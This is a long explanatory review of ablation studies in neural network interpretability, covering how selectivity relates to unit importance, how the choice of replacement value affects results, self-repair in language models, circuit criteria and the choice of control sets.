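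They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that methods based on finding the input that most activates a unit might be misleading. But they measured selectivity only for whole classes, and left open whether the result extends to features such as edges or textures.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the ablations but also measured the drop in accuracy for each class. They used two image networks, AlexNet and ResNet18, trained either on ImageNet or on Places, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing an AlexNet unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy on Places from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy for youth hostels by 23 percentage points and for bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for the waterfall class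 by 50 points. For more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy for at least one class by more than 10 points.

Selectivity was again a poor guide to overall damage, and the more selective units tended to do slightly less of it. But it was a good guide to the largest loss in any single class. Both can be true because overall accuracy is an average over the classes. The 23-point loss for youth hostels contributes only 23/365, or 0.06 points, to the overall figure. Two invented units show how the ranking can reverse:

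| | Loss in each of 3 classes (points) | Loss in each of the other 362 (points) | Overall loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective unit | 20 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Unselective unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The unselective unit is three times as important as the selective one when measured by overall accuracy, but the selective unit is forty times as important when measured by the worst-affected class. Ablation can also improve accuracy for some classes, which further hides the losses in others in the overall figure.

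The largest of 365 class losses can be high by luck, since even an ablation that disturbed the network's answers at random would badly affect some class. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues rotated the axes of a layer at random, removed one of the new directions at a time, and took the largest class loss in the same way. Removing actual units produced larger losses than removing random directions, so luck does not explain the result.

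They also tested whether a unit's selectivity could predict which class its removal would hurt most. They trained a simple classifier on units from three copies of AlexNet, each trained from a different random starting point, and tested it on units from two other copies. Using each unit's selectivity for all 365 classes, the classifier predicted the worst-hit class correctly 38% of the time, compared with roughly 0.3% for uniform guessing. The relationship is strong, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

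In another experiment, they removed units one after another, each time choosing the one that most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five units chosen this way lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. This shows that a few units can matter a great deal to one class, but it is not evidence about selectivity, because the search chose units by how much removing them reduced accuracy.

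Averaging accuracy over classes understates the importance of specialised units most when there are many classes. If a unit affects only one class and all classes are equally common, removing it can lower overall accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points with 365 classes, but by up to 10 points with ten classes. Selectivity still didn't predict importance in the digit and CIFAR-10 networks, which had only ten classes, so something besides averaging must have contributed to that result.

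Both effects are easier to see in a very small network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a network with hidden layers of 20 and 10 units to recognise digits, and it reached 94.6% accuracy. Removing unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and accuracy on each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 by more than 80 points. Removing unit 19 mainly affected the digit 1 and lowered overall accuracy by 11.6 points. Unit 19 is much easier to describe, and removing it did about as much overall damage as one would expect from a unit that serves a single digit, but unit 12 mattered far more to the task.

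Meyes and colleagues also removed units in pairs and found that some pairs did more damage than the sum of the two units' separate effects. For one pair, more than half of the images of the digit 6 were recognised after either unit was removed alone but not after both were. Such redundancy makes each unit look unimportant in a test that removes one at a time. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports that an earlier study by Amjad and colleagues confirmed the weak results for single units but found signs that selectivity was beneficial when many units were removed cumulatively.

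### Training networks to be less selective

Leavitt and Morcos looked for an alternative to ablation partly because of redundancy and partly because ablation removes a unit from a network that has already learned to work with it. The damage shows how much the trained network depends on that unit, but not whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place. A correlation between selectivity and importance does not show this either.

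They therefore changed selectivity during training. Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which normally measures only how wrong the network's answers are. They added a term for selectivity:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity.

The mean is taken over the units in each layer and then over the layers. With a negative α, selective units increase the loss, so training discourages them. A positive α encourages them, and α = 0 leaves training unchanged. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, because a classifier's outputs have to be selective. They trained 20 networks from different random starting points for each setting.

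The results for three image networks, one of them a variant of VGG16, were as follows:

| Network and images | Selectivity, as a share of its usual level | Change in test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | 63% | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 34% | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 40% | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 5% | About −2 points |
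| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 20% | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 10% | About −1 point |

Encouraging selectivity had the opposite effect. Accuracy in ResNet18 fell significantly even at the weakest setting tested, and it dropped from about 52% to about 25% at α = 5. At a setting where accuracy had already fallen, most units were still active for at least 80% of images. This suggests that the damage wasn't caused by units becoming mostly silent, which would easily give them high scores on the index.

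A network could satisfy the penalty without giving up selectivity by moving the class information from single units to diagonal directions, as in the recurrent networks that Saha and colleagues studied. Leavitt and Morcos first checked for this by comparing layers using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in two networks that match best and gives the same answer if one network's activations are rotated. Networks trained with the penalty differed more from ordinary networks than from one another, at every setting but the mildest in ResNet18. Rotation alone therefore cannot explain the change, but this comparison does not show that the change was a loss of selectivity.

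The second check searched each layer for the set of directions with the highest possible selectivity index. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew stronger, so selectivity had declined in the layer as a whole and not only in its individual units. However, the maximum always stayed above the selectivity of the units. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, so the networks still had class-selective directions available, at least near the output.

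Leavitt and Morcos conclude that selective units are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for good performance. This is compatible with the damage Zhou and colleagues observed, because a normally trained network may rely on its bed unit to recognise bedrooms even though a differently trained network could recognise them without one. The penalty may have improved ResNet18's accuracy through some other effect on training, since a term added to the loss can change more than the property it measures.

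Later work suggests that the value of selectivity depends on what the network has to do and on the stage of training. In a follow-up study, Leavitt and Morcos found that reducing selectivity made networks more robust to naturally occurring image corruptions, while increasing it made them more robust to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to cause errors. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity matters for learning during the first passes through the training data. A network might therefore need selective units early in training but not need many of them later.

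### Selectivity combined with activity

Other measures might predict a unit's importance better than selectivity alone. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) compared three measures in small convolutional networks trained on digits, handwritten Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They recorded how active each unit was, computed its class selectivity index, and measured how selectively its removal damaged one class. They calculated the third measure by putting losses of accuracy, instead of activations, into the selectivity formula. If removing a unit lowers accuracy by 12 points on trousers and by an average of 3 on other clothes, the result is (12 − 3)/(12 + 3) = 0.6. Removing a unit can also raise accuracy, which can make this ratio negative or greater than 1, so they rescaled the positive and negative values separately.

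Meyes and colleagues then drew maps that placed units with similar activity close together and coloured them by each measure. The coloured regions differed between measures. The units most active for a class were often not the most selective for it, and neither group matched the units whose removal most harmed performance on that class. They conclude that no single measure adequately describes a unit's role.

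The evidence is mostly visual, and the accompanying statistics are weak. For example, one analysis tested whether classes that are easier to tell apart have more units devoted to them, using two ways of counting such units in each of three networks. Only one of the six correlations was significant (r = 0.68, p = 0.03). It was based on ten classes and would not remain significant after Bonferroni correction.

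Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, combined two of the measures instead of comparing them. They studied AlexNet with 50 image classes, and VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 with eight. For each class and layer, they sorted the units by selectivity into four bands of equal size. Selectivity here was the plain difference between a unit's average activation for that class and for others. They then split each band into four by average activation, which gave 16 groups of equal size that could be compared with each other.

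They removed one group at a time and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of possible answers. In all four networks, removing the group that was both most selective and most active caused the largest fall. In AlexNet, removing neighbouring groups did far less damage, while in MobileNetV2 and ResNet101 other groups mattered too. The size of the effect varied by class. In one layer of AlexNet, removing the most selective and active group pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places, but removing any one group, in any layer, never pushed "junco", a kind of bird, down by more than 60.

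These numbers do not translate directly into accuracy. If the correct answer falls from first place to second, the network's response becomes wrong, but the fall counts as only one place. A fall from 300th to 600th counts as 300 places, even though the response was already wrong.

Hayne and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the class from the units' activations, on each group of units. Probes worked best on units that responded more to the class than to other images, and on units that responded less to it. A unit that responds weakly to bookcases, for example, helps to identify them. Yet removing the units that responded less did not impair the network's ability to recognise the class, so a probe can find information in units that the network does not depend on.

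This could explain the weak results of 2018. Units with the same selectivity can differ greatly in activity, like the two units with an index of 0.5 in the earlier example. A unit affects the next layer through its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights, so silencing a weakly active unit usually changes little. Ranking units by selectivity alone mixes weakly and strongly active units, and their effects average out. But the ablation method may account for part of the larger effect of strongly active units, because setting a unit to zero moves a strongly active unit further from its normal state than a weakly active one.

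### Chinese and English in language models

Studies of language models conflict in a similar way. Leavitt and Morcos review one study in which removing units selective for linguistic features did more damage than removing less selective ones, and another in which removing a well-known "sentiment neuron" had ambiguous effects. The 2026 audit by Wu and colleagues shows how the choice of ranking can affect such results. One claim it tested was that its 17 models, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, have separate neurons for Chinese and English.

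The team used 44 matched sentences in each language, 32 to choose the neurons and 12 to test them. They ranked the neurons, set the top fraction for one language to zero, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next piece of text in each language. They call the result Chinese selectivity if removing the "Chinese" neurons hurts Chinese more than English, and English selectivity if removing the "English" neurons hurts English more than Chinese. Although they are called selectivity, these scores measure damage from ablation, so they are evidence of specialisation.

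The main ranking used gradient times activation. The gradient is the rate at which the model's prediction error changes as a neuron's activation changes. Multiplying it by the activation gives an estimate of how much the error would change if the activation fell to zero:

change in error ≈ −activation × gradient.

The audit ranked neurons by the average absolute size of this product over the text, which estimates their importance without removing each one in turn. The estimate may be inaccurate because the gradient describes the effect of small changes in activation, and the gradient may be quite different by the time the activation reaches zero.

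The alternative ranking used activation magnitude, the difference between how strongly a neuron fires for one language and for the other. This measures selectivity but does not reflect how later layers use the signal. Suppose two neurons have zero activation on English text. On Chinese text, the first has an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01, while the second has an activation of 2 and a gradient of 0.3. Activation magnitude ranks the first neuron higher (10 against 2), but gradient times activation ranks the second higher (0.6 against 0.1).

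The two rankings gave different pictures of the models:

| Ranking | Models tested | Significant Chinese selectivity | Significant English selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Activation magnitude | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Gradient times activation suggests that Chinese depends on its own neurons in every model and that English usually does not. With activation magnitude, the two languages look equally easy to localise, at seven out of nine each. Wu and colleagues say that the asymmetry "flips", but the equal counts suggest that it disappeared rather than reversed.

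The effect on Chinese could be very large. In one example from Llama-3.1-8B, removing the "Chinese" neurons raised the average surprisal of a Chinese sentence by 10.7 nats, so the probability the model gave to each correct token fell by a factor of about 44,000 on geometric average. For an English sentence, surprisal rose by 0.5 nats, a factor of about 1.6.

Only the five models with significant selectivity for both languages showed a full double dissociation under the main ranking. A weaker test, which adds the two selectivity scores, was significant in all 17 models, but a large score for one language can offset a negative score for the other. In Llama-3.1-70B, the scores were +8.8 for Chinese and −4.2 for English, so the sum was positive even though removing the "English" neurons hurt Chinese more than English on average.

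Wu and colleagues conclude that most of the models contain some localisable language-specific structure, but that the ranking method affects which language appears localised and how clearly. There were only 12 test sentences per language, so a missing effect for English may also be due to too little data. They recommend using larger test sets and repeating the ablations with each neuron set to its average activation instead of zero.

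## What does removing a neuron prove?

Researchers ablate a neuron by replacing its activation with another value, because later layers still require an input there. Any damage that follows may come from losing the neuron's contribution or from the replacement value. A lack of damage does not prove that the network wasn't using the neuron, because other components can make up for the loss.

### What to put in the neuron's place

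Researchers mostly choose among these replacements:

| Method | What replaces the unit's activation |
|---|---|
| Zero | The number 0 |
| Mean | Its average over many inputs |
| Peak | The value it takes most often |
| Resampling | Its activation on another input, chosen at random |
| Counterfactual | Its activation on an edited copy of the same input |
| Optimal | The constant that changes the network's answers least |

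An invented example shows how zero can do damage that has nothing to do with a unit's function. Unit A outputs about 10 for every input. Unit B, in the next layer, combines A with a signal s from the rest of the network:

B = max(0, A + s − 8).

The signal s varies between −1 and 3 and carries information that the network needs.

| | A | A + s − 8 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 10 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, rising with s |
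| A set to zero | 0 | −9 to −5 | Always 0 |
| A set to its mean | 10 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5, rising with s |

Setting A to zero destroys the signal s, so performance collapses and A looks essential. But A's output is always 10, so it carries no information about the input. The network needs that 10, but a constant could supply it. During training, B never received a sum below 1, and the later layers were not trained on a B that is always 0. Researchers call such internal states out of distribution.

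Replacing a unit's activation with its mean fixes this case but fails in others. If the activation is −5 for half of all inputs and +5 for the other half, its mean is 0, a value it never takes. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found units in the language model RoBERTa whose activation distributions have two peaks, neither at zero.

Resampling always supplies a value that the unit really produces, but that value may conflict with activity in the rest of the network. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, the loss of information about the current input, from spoofing, the introduction of false information. They use a standard test in which GPT-2 small, an early language model, has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". If a component normally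 passes on the name John, deleting its information makes the model's prediction of who receives the apple less certain. Replacing its activation with one from a sentence about Alice and Tom may instead push the model towards predicting "Tom", or create a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

Only deletion measures what the component contributed, so Li and Janson look for the replacement that adds the least spoofing. If M(x) is the network's answer to input x, and M(x, a) is its answer when a constant a replaces the component's output, they choose

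a* = argmin E[ L(M(x, a), M(x)) ],

where L measures how far the two answers differ and E is the average over inputs for the task. They find a* approximately, by starting from the mean and adjusting it in small steps.

No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than a*, the best constant. Zero and the mean are constants, so neither can do less damage. Resampling uses a different value each time, but its average damage is an average of the damage each value would do as a constant, which cannot be lower than the minimum. Any extra damage from these methods must be spoofing, where the replacement value misleads the later layers, because a* removes just as much information about the input. Some spoofing may remain even with a*, if every possible value is misleading.

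### How much the choice matters

Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and each MLP block in GPT-2 small on the John and Mary task. (An MLP block is a layer of ordinary neurons, which alternates with the attention layers.) For the median component, optimal ablation did the following share of the damage done by each other method:

| Other method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of it |
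|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% |
| Resampling | 17.7% |
| Mean | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual, with different names in the sentence | 88.9% |

Zero ablation thus made a typical component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation did. The two methods also ranked components differently. Li and Janson compared each ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which they consider the best of the earlier methods, and found a rank correlation of 0.59 for zero ablation and 0.91 for optimal ablation. Counterfactual ablation is an imperfect standard, though, because someone has to design suitable edits for each task, and the edited sentence still contains much of the original's information.

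Pochinkov and colleagues got a different order when they ablated single units instead of whole components. They randomly chose half of the units in the attention layers of several models and replaced their activations. For resampling, they fed the text models random characters, random tokens or machine-written text, and the image model random pixels.

| Replacement | Mistral 7B (text) | RoBERTa (text) | ViT (images) |
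|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% correct | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Peak | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Resampling | 17.9% to 27.0% | 16.1% to 24.8% | 39.3% |

Here zero ablation did only slightly more harm than mean ablation, and resampling did by far the most. Most of these units have activations centred on zero, unlike a unit stuck at 10, so zero is close to their usual state. Resampling from random characters also brings in stranger values than resampling from ordinary sentences would. When the team ablated 90% of the units in RoBERTa, zero ablation did less harm than peak or mean ablation, so no method was best in every case.

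*Causal scrubbing*, an appendix to a proposal for testing explanations of networks, argues for resampling a component's value rather than setting it to zero or its mean, partly because a constant can push the network's output in one direction. Suppose that setting an irrelevant component to its mean raises every prediction by 3. If a prediction was 5 too high, the error grows to 8 and the component looks useful, but if it was 5 too low, the error shrinks to 2 and the component looks harmful.

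The disagreement with Li and Janson is partly about what claim the ablation should test. Resampling is a suitably strict test of whether a component is irrelevant, because swapping one ordinary value of an irrelevant component for another should change nothing. If the question is how much the component's information contributes to performance, resampling overestimates the contribution, and optimal ablation comes closer. A researcher who reports only that "ablation reduced accuracy by 20 points" has left out the ablation method, which can change the figure several times over.

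### When ablation shows nothing

Suppose two units, A and B, each detect dogs in photographs, and the network answers "dog" if either is active.

| Units ablated | Dogs recognised |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| A | 90% |
| B | 90% |
| A and B | 10% |

A researcher who tests one unit at a time will conclude that neither A nor B matters, although together they account for almost all of the network's ability to recognise dogs. The redundant pair of units that Meyes and colleagues found in their digit network was a milder case. Testing every pair is rarely practical, since the 131,072 units in the earlier language model example form about 8.6 billion pairs. Even testing every pair would miss the detector if the network had a third copy of it.

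In this example, both detectors are always active. A network can also contain a backup that does nothing until another component fails, and then the result of removing that component depends on the value that replaces its output. *Causal scrubbing* describes a network with three modules trained with dropout, a technique that randomly silences components during training. The network normally uses modules 1 and 2, but it has learned to switch from module 2 to module 3 when module 2 outputs zero, as it would under dropout. Zero ablation triggers this backup, so module 2 looks useless. Resampling gives module 2 a normal-looking but wrong output, so the backup stays idle and performance falls.

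Optimal ablation would also miss module 2. It uses the constant that does the least harm, so it can never cause more damage than setting the module's output to zero, which causes almost none. Optimal ablation is the best method for avoiding exaggeration of a component's importance, but for the same reason it is the most likely to miss a component that has a backup.

### Self-repair in language models

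Language models compensate for ablations even when trained without dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied one such model, with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time by substituting activations from 15 other prompts.

Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways, both based on the logit, the score that the model gives to a possible next word. A layer's direct effect is what its output adds to the logit of the model's preferred word while everything else stays fixed. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when researchers ablate the layer and let the change affect all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, since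 ablating a layer also removes information that later layers might use.

The reason was that later layers changed their output, in two ways. Sometimes another attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. In addition, late MLP layers normally lower the score of the preferred word, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was gone. These invented numbers show how the two responses combine:

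| Contribution to the preferred word's logit | Intact | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | +2.0 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | +0.5 | +1.3 |
| Late MLP layers | −1.0 | −0.4 |
| Everything else | +3.0 | +3.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 3.9 |

The ablated layer's direct effect is 2.0, but the logit falls by only 0.6 because later layers restore 1.4, or 70%, of the loss. McGrath and colleagues found roughly the same share in the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that depth came from MLP layers suppressing the logit less, and very little came from other layers increasing their contribution to it.

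Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked whether the same happens with ordinary text and with single attention heads, which are much smaller than layers. They define

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, including in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of text. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model compensated so much that its prediction improved.

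Some of this repair has little to do with backups. Before a language model computes its logits, a step called LayerNorm divides the final list of numbers by a measure of its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the list smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows. The change in the logit from this step alone is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

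Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution, although no other component has taken over its function.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as rough. The replacement value matters here too. For one head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The LayerNorm scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with a resampled value, 99% with the mean and 100% with zero. They advise researchers to avoid zero ablation or to hold the LayerNorm scale fixed.

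Individual neurons also contribute to self-repair by suppressing a word less after the head that promoted it is ablated. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most restored at least 10% of the ablated head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons involved vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most for more than 16% of tokens, so ablating a short, fixed list of neurons would not remove all the backups.

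More recent work suggests that the suppression is part of how many models normally operate. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used cosine similarity to compare what neighbouring layers add to a model's internal state. Cosine similarity is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, the similarity between neighbours averaged about −0.2 in undamaged runs. For independent random lists of 4,096 numbers, a similarity of −0.1 would be about six standard deviations from zero. When the comparison used realistic outputs drawn independently from each layer, a typical case was still about three standard deviations out.

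When Patrawala and colleagues then doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the missing contribution's direction, especially early in the network. Ablating a layer can therefore remove both its contribution and the correction that would have followed, which makes the net effect smaller. They caution that complete removal creates an abnormal state, and that the compensation may have a separate cause.

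Self-repair makes small ablation effects hard to interpret, but Rushing and Nanda expect ablation to still reveal the most important components, because the repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Researchers are most likely to misjudge the borderline cases. Comparing a component's direct effect with its total effect can reveal some of these cases, since a large direct effect and a small total effect suggest compensation.

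### Necessary, sufficient, minimal and unique

A set of units is necessary for a behaviour if removing the set destroys the behaviour. It is sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any member makes it insufficient, and a minimal sufficient set is unique if no other exists.

The dog detectors A and B can be compared with a network in which the answer "dog" requires both units:

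| Set | Either unit is enough | Both units are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary, not sufficient |
| B alone | Sufficient, not necessary | Necessary, not sufficient |
| A and B | Necessary and sufficient, not minimal | Necessary, sufficient and minimal |

Ordinary ablation tests only necessity. If removing a neuron destroys a behaviour, the neuron is necessary when its activation is replaced in that particular way, but it may be one of hundreds that are. A neuron whose removal changes nothing may still be sufficient for the behaviour.

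The number of minimal sufficient sets grows quickly when units are redundant. Suppose a network recognises dogs whenever at least three of six detectors are active, and all six respond to dogs. Any three detectors form a minimal sufficient set, so there are 20 such sets. Two researchers could each show that their set is sufficient and minimal, even though the two sets have no unit in common and neither includes all the dog detectors.

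These distinctions matter most for research on circuits. A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that supposedly carries out a task. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers ablate everything else, so the choice of replacement affects thousands of connections at once. Li and Janson searched for circuits of 1,000 connections that could do the John and Mary task. With optimal ablation of the rest, the best circuit's answers were 88% closer to the full model's than with resampling, 62% closer than with mean ablation, and 32% closer than with counterfactual ablation.

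The choice of replacement also affected how Li and Janson assessed a circuit that other researchers had worked out by hand for this task. With the three older methods, an automated search found smaller circuits with 84% to 85% less error, which suggests that the hand-built circuit is poor. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because the hand-built circuit is based on a detailed study of the model. That argument assumes the study was right, but such a test should help establish whether it was.

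*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) sets out criteria for a circuit and statistical tests for them. The tests examine how far the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. Preservation corresponds to sufficiency. Localisation is close to necessity, since a behaviour that survives without the circuit must also have a basis elsewhere. Minimality counts against a circuit that passes the other two tests only because it includes much of the network.

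They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had written into a model by hand, matched the ideal properties. This is a useful check on the tests because the correct answer was known. The circuits discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

Redundancy is one reason a correctly identified circuit might fail a criterion. If either dog detector, A or B, is enough to produce the behaviour, no set of units can meet all three criteria. A alone preserves the behaviour and is minimal, but the behaviour survives without it. A and B together localise the behaviour, but the pair is not minimal because either could be dropped. A failed test can therefore reflect how the network is organised rather than a poor choice of units. Passing does not establish uniqueness in practice either, because real circuits meet the criteria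 to varying degrees and another circuit might score just as well.

### Two sets of heads in Mamba-2

*A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) directly tested whether a different way of choosing components would select different ones. It used Mamba-2, a language model that keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier word. Gates control how strongly each new token changes the summary. The model's heads, unlike attention heads, are groups of channels that share a gate. Many gates respond strongly to boundaries such as line breaks or the marker that opens a text.

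In a model with 2.7 billion parameters, Jiang and Zhang chose 254 heads whose gates responded selectively to the opening marker. They also chose the 254 heads with the highest activation. The two sets shared 13 heads, about as many as two random draws of 254 from the model's 5,120 heads would share. In a smaller model, two sets of 251 shared 11 heads.

They silenced each set of heads and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the first eight tokens of a text and at predicting line breaks. The figures below give the damage in nats, minus the average damage from silencing 30 random sets of the same size. A negative figure means silencing the set did less damage than silencing a random set did on average.

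| Model and prediction | Selective set | High-activation set | Selective set without shared heads | High-activation set without shared heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, opening tokens | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, line breaks | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, opening tokens | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, line breaks | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

In the larger model, removing either set had comparable effects, so a researcher who used only one method could have presented its heads as the ones responsible. But the last two columns show that, for opening tokens in the larger model, removing the high-activation set without the 13 shared heads did no more damage than removing random heads, so the set's effect depended on the heads that both methods had found. Line breaks in the larger model were the only case in which removing each set without the shared heads still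 did clear damage.

The damage from removing either set of heads in Mamba-2 fits the right-hand column of the earlier table, where A and B are two necessary parts of one mechanism, better than it fits two alternative circuits. If either set were enough alone, removing the other should have done little harm. To show that each set is sufficient, a researcher would have to keep one and ablate the rest. The study does show that one selection method can miss many heads that matter.

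The signal used to choose the selective heads was also a poor guide to how they affect the model. Changing the input-dependent part of their gates altered the prediction error by at most 0.16 nats, while silencing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The heads were important, however. Without them, the larger model failed all 30 trials of a test that required it to retrieve a fact from a long text. It passed all 30 when intact and all 30 when the same number of randomly chosen heads were removed instead.

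Jiang and Zhang preregistered their main experiments but added the comparison without shared heads later, and the intervals for that comparison come from only 30 documents. They recommend choosing components by a second method as well and ablating the ones that only one of the two methods selected. This took two extra ablation runs in their study.

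## Which other units should be removed for comparison?

If removing a set of units lowers accuracy by 30 points, the damage may have little to do with what those units respond to. Removing any set of the same size, or any set from the same layers, might have done as much harm. Researchers test these explanations by ablating control sets. A control set can rule out an explanation only if it matches the original set on the relevant feature, so a control matched only for size leaves the layers as a possible cause.

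Take set A from the earlier network that sorts animals and vehicles, whose removal cost 30 points on animals. These invented figures show what might happen as the control sets become more like A:

| Control sets share with A | Average loss from controls (points) | A's loss minus the controls' (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 2 | 28 |
| Also layers | 8 | 22 |
| Also type of module | 10 | 20 |
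| Also level of activity | 17 | 13 |
| Also distance moved by the ablation | 19 | 11 |

A still stands out in the last row, but by 11 points instead of 28. A researcher who looked only at the first row would have attributed to A's units damage that equally active units in the same position also cause.

### Number, layers and module type

Matching the number of units excludes the explanation that any removal of that size is harmful. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, looked for neurons on which everything a language model does depends. They gave each model four prompts, covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems, and kept the neurons that were among the most active for all four. They then removed growing fractions of this list until performance collapsed, and called the neurons removed at that point "keystone" neurons. (Their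 neurons are the separate outputs of the model's weight matrices, including those inside attention layers.)

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removing 90 keystone neurons, out of about 1.2 million neurons in total, reduced accuracy on all four benchmarks to zero, while removing 90 random neurons changed no score by more than about two points. Ji and colleagues also asked how many random neurons they would have to remove to do the same damage. The table shows two of the benchmarks and perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing among, so higher is worse.

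| Neurons removed | General knowledge | Mathematics | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% | 12 |
| 1,408 random | 70.5% | 47.8% | 12 |
| 14,272 random | 49.7% | 13.0% | 19 |
| 43,136 random | 21.4% | 0% | 142 |
| 71,936 random | 18.6% | 0% | 447 |
| 100,800 random | 4.4% | 0% | 1,647 |
| 144,064 random | 0% | 0% | 7,910 |
| 90 keystone | 0% | 0% | 522 |

A sweep like this is more informative than a single control of equal size because it expresses the effect as a number of ordinary neurons. The 90 keystone neurons matter as much as about 144,000 random ones when judged by accuracy, and as much as 72,000 to 101,000 when judged by perplexity. The sweep also answers the possible objection that Ji and colleagues adjusted the size of the keystone set until the model failed. They also increased the size of the random sets, which had to be about 1,600 times larger than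 the keystone set before the model failed.

Removing comparison units from the same layers as the chosen units helps exclude the explanation that removing any units from those layers is destructive. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) reports a clear example in the language model OLMo 1B, which was tested on continuing sequences such as days of the week. Xu chose the five attention heads that attended most strongly to the latest item, all of which were in the first layer. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 points, but removing five other heads from the same layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average. Most of the damage therefore did not depend on choosing those particular heads, and control heads drawn from the whole network would have hidden this.

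This example also shows a limit of matching. The intact model's accuracy was 80.5%, so removing the chosen heads reduced it to zero, the largest loss possible. Removing the controls already caused a loss of 57.5 points, so no set of heads could exceed that loss by more than 23 points. It is therefore hard to measure how special five heads are in a layer where every removal is destructive, unless the researcher finds a milder ablation or a more finely graded measure of performance.

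Each layer of a language model contains several types of module, so a control matched by layer can still draw mostly from a less sensitive type. Ji and colleagues therefore removed the same number of random neurons from one type of weight matrix at a time. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy in mathematics fell from 74.8% to 62.8% when they removed neurons from the matrices that produce attention "keys", but rose slightly, to 76.4%, for the first matrix of the MLP blocks. The type of module clearly matters, although no type produced a drop close to the collapse caused by removing keystone neurons.

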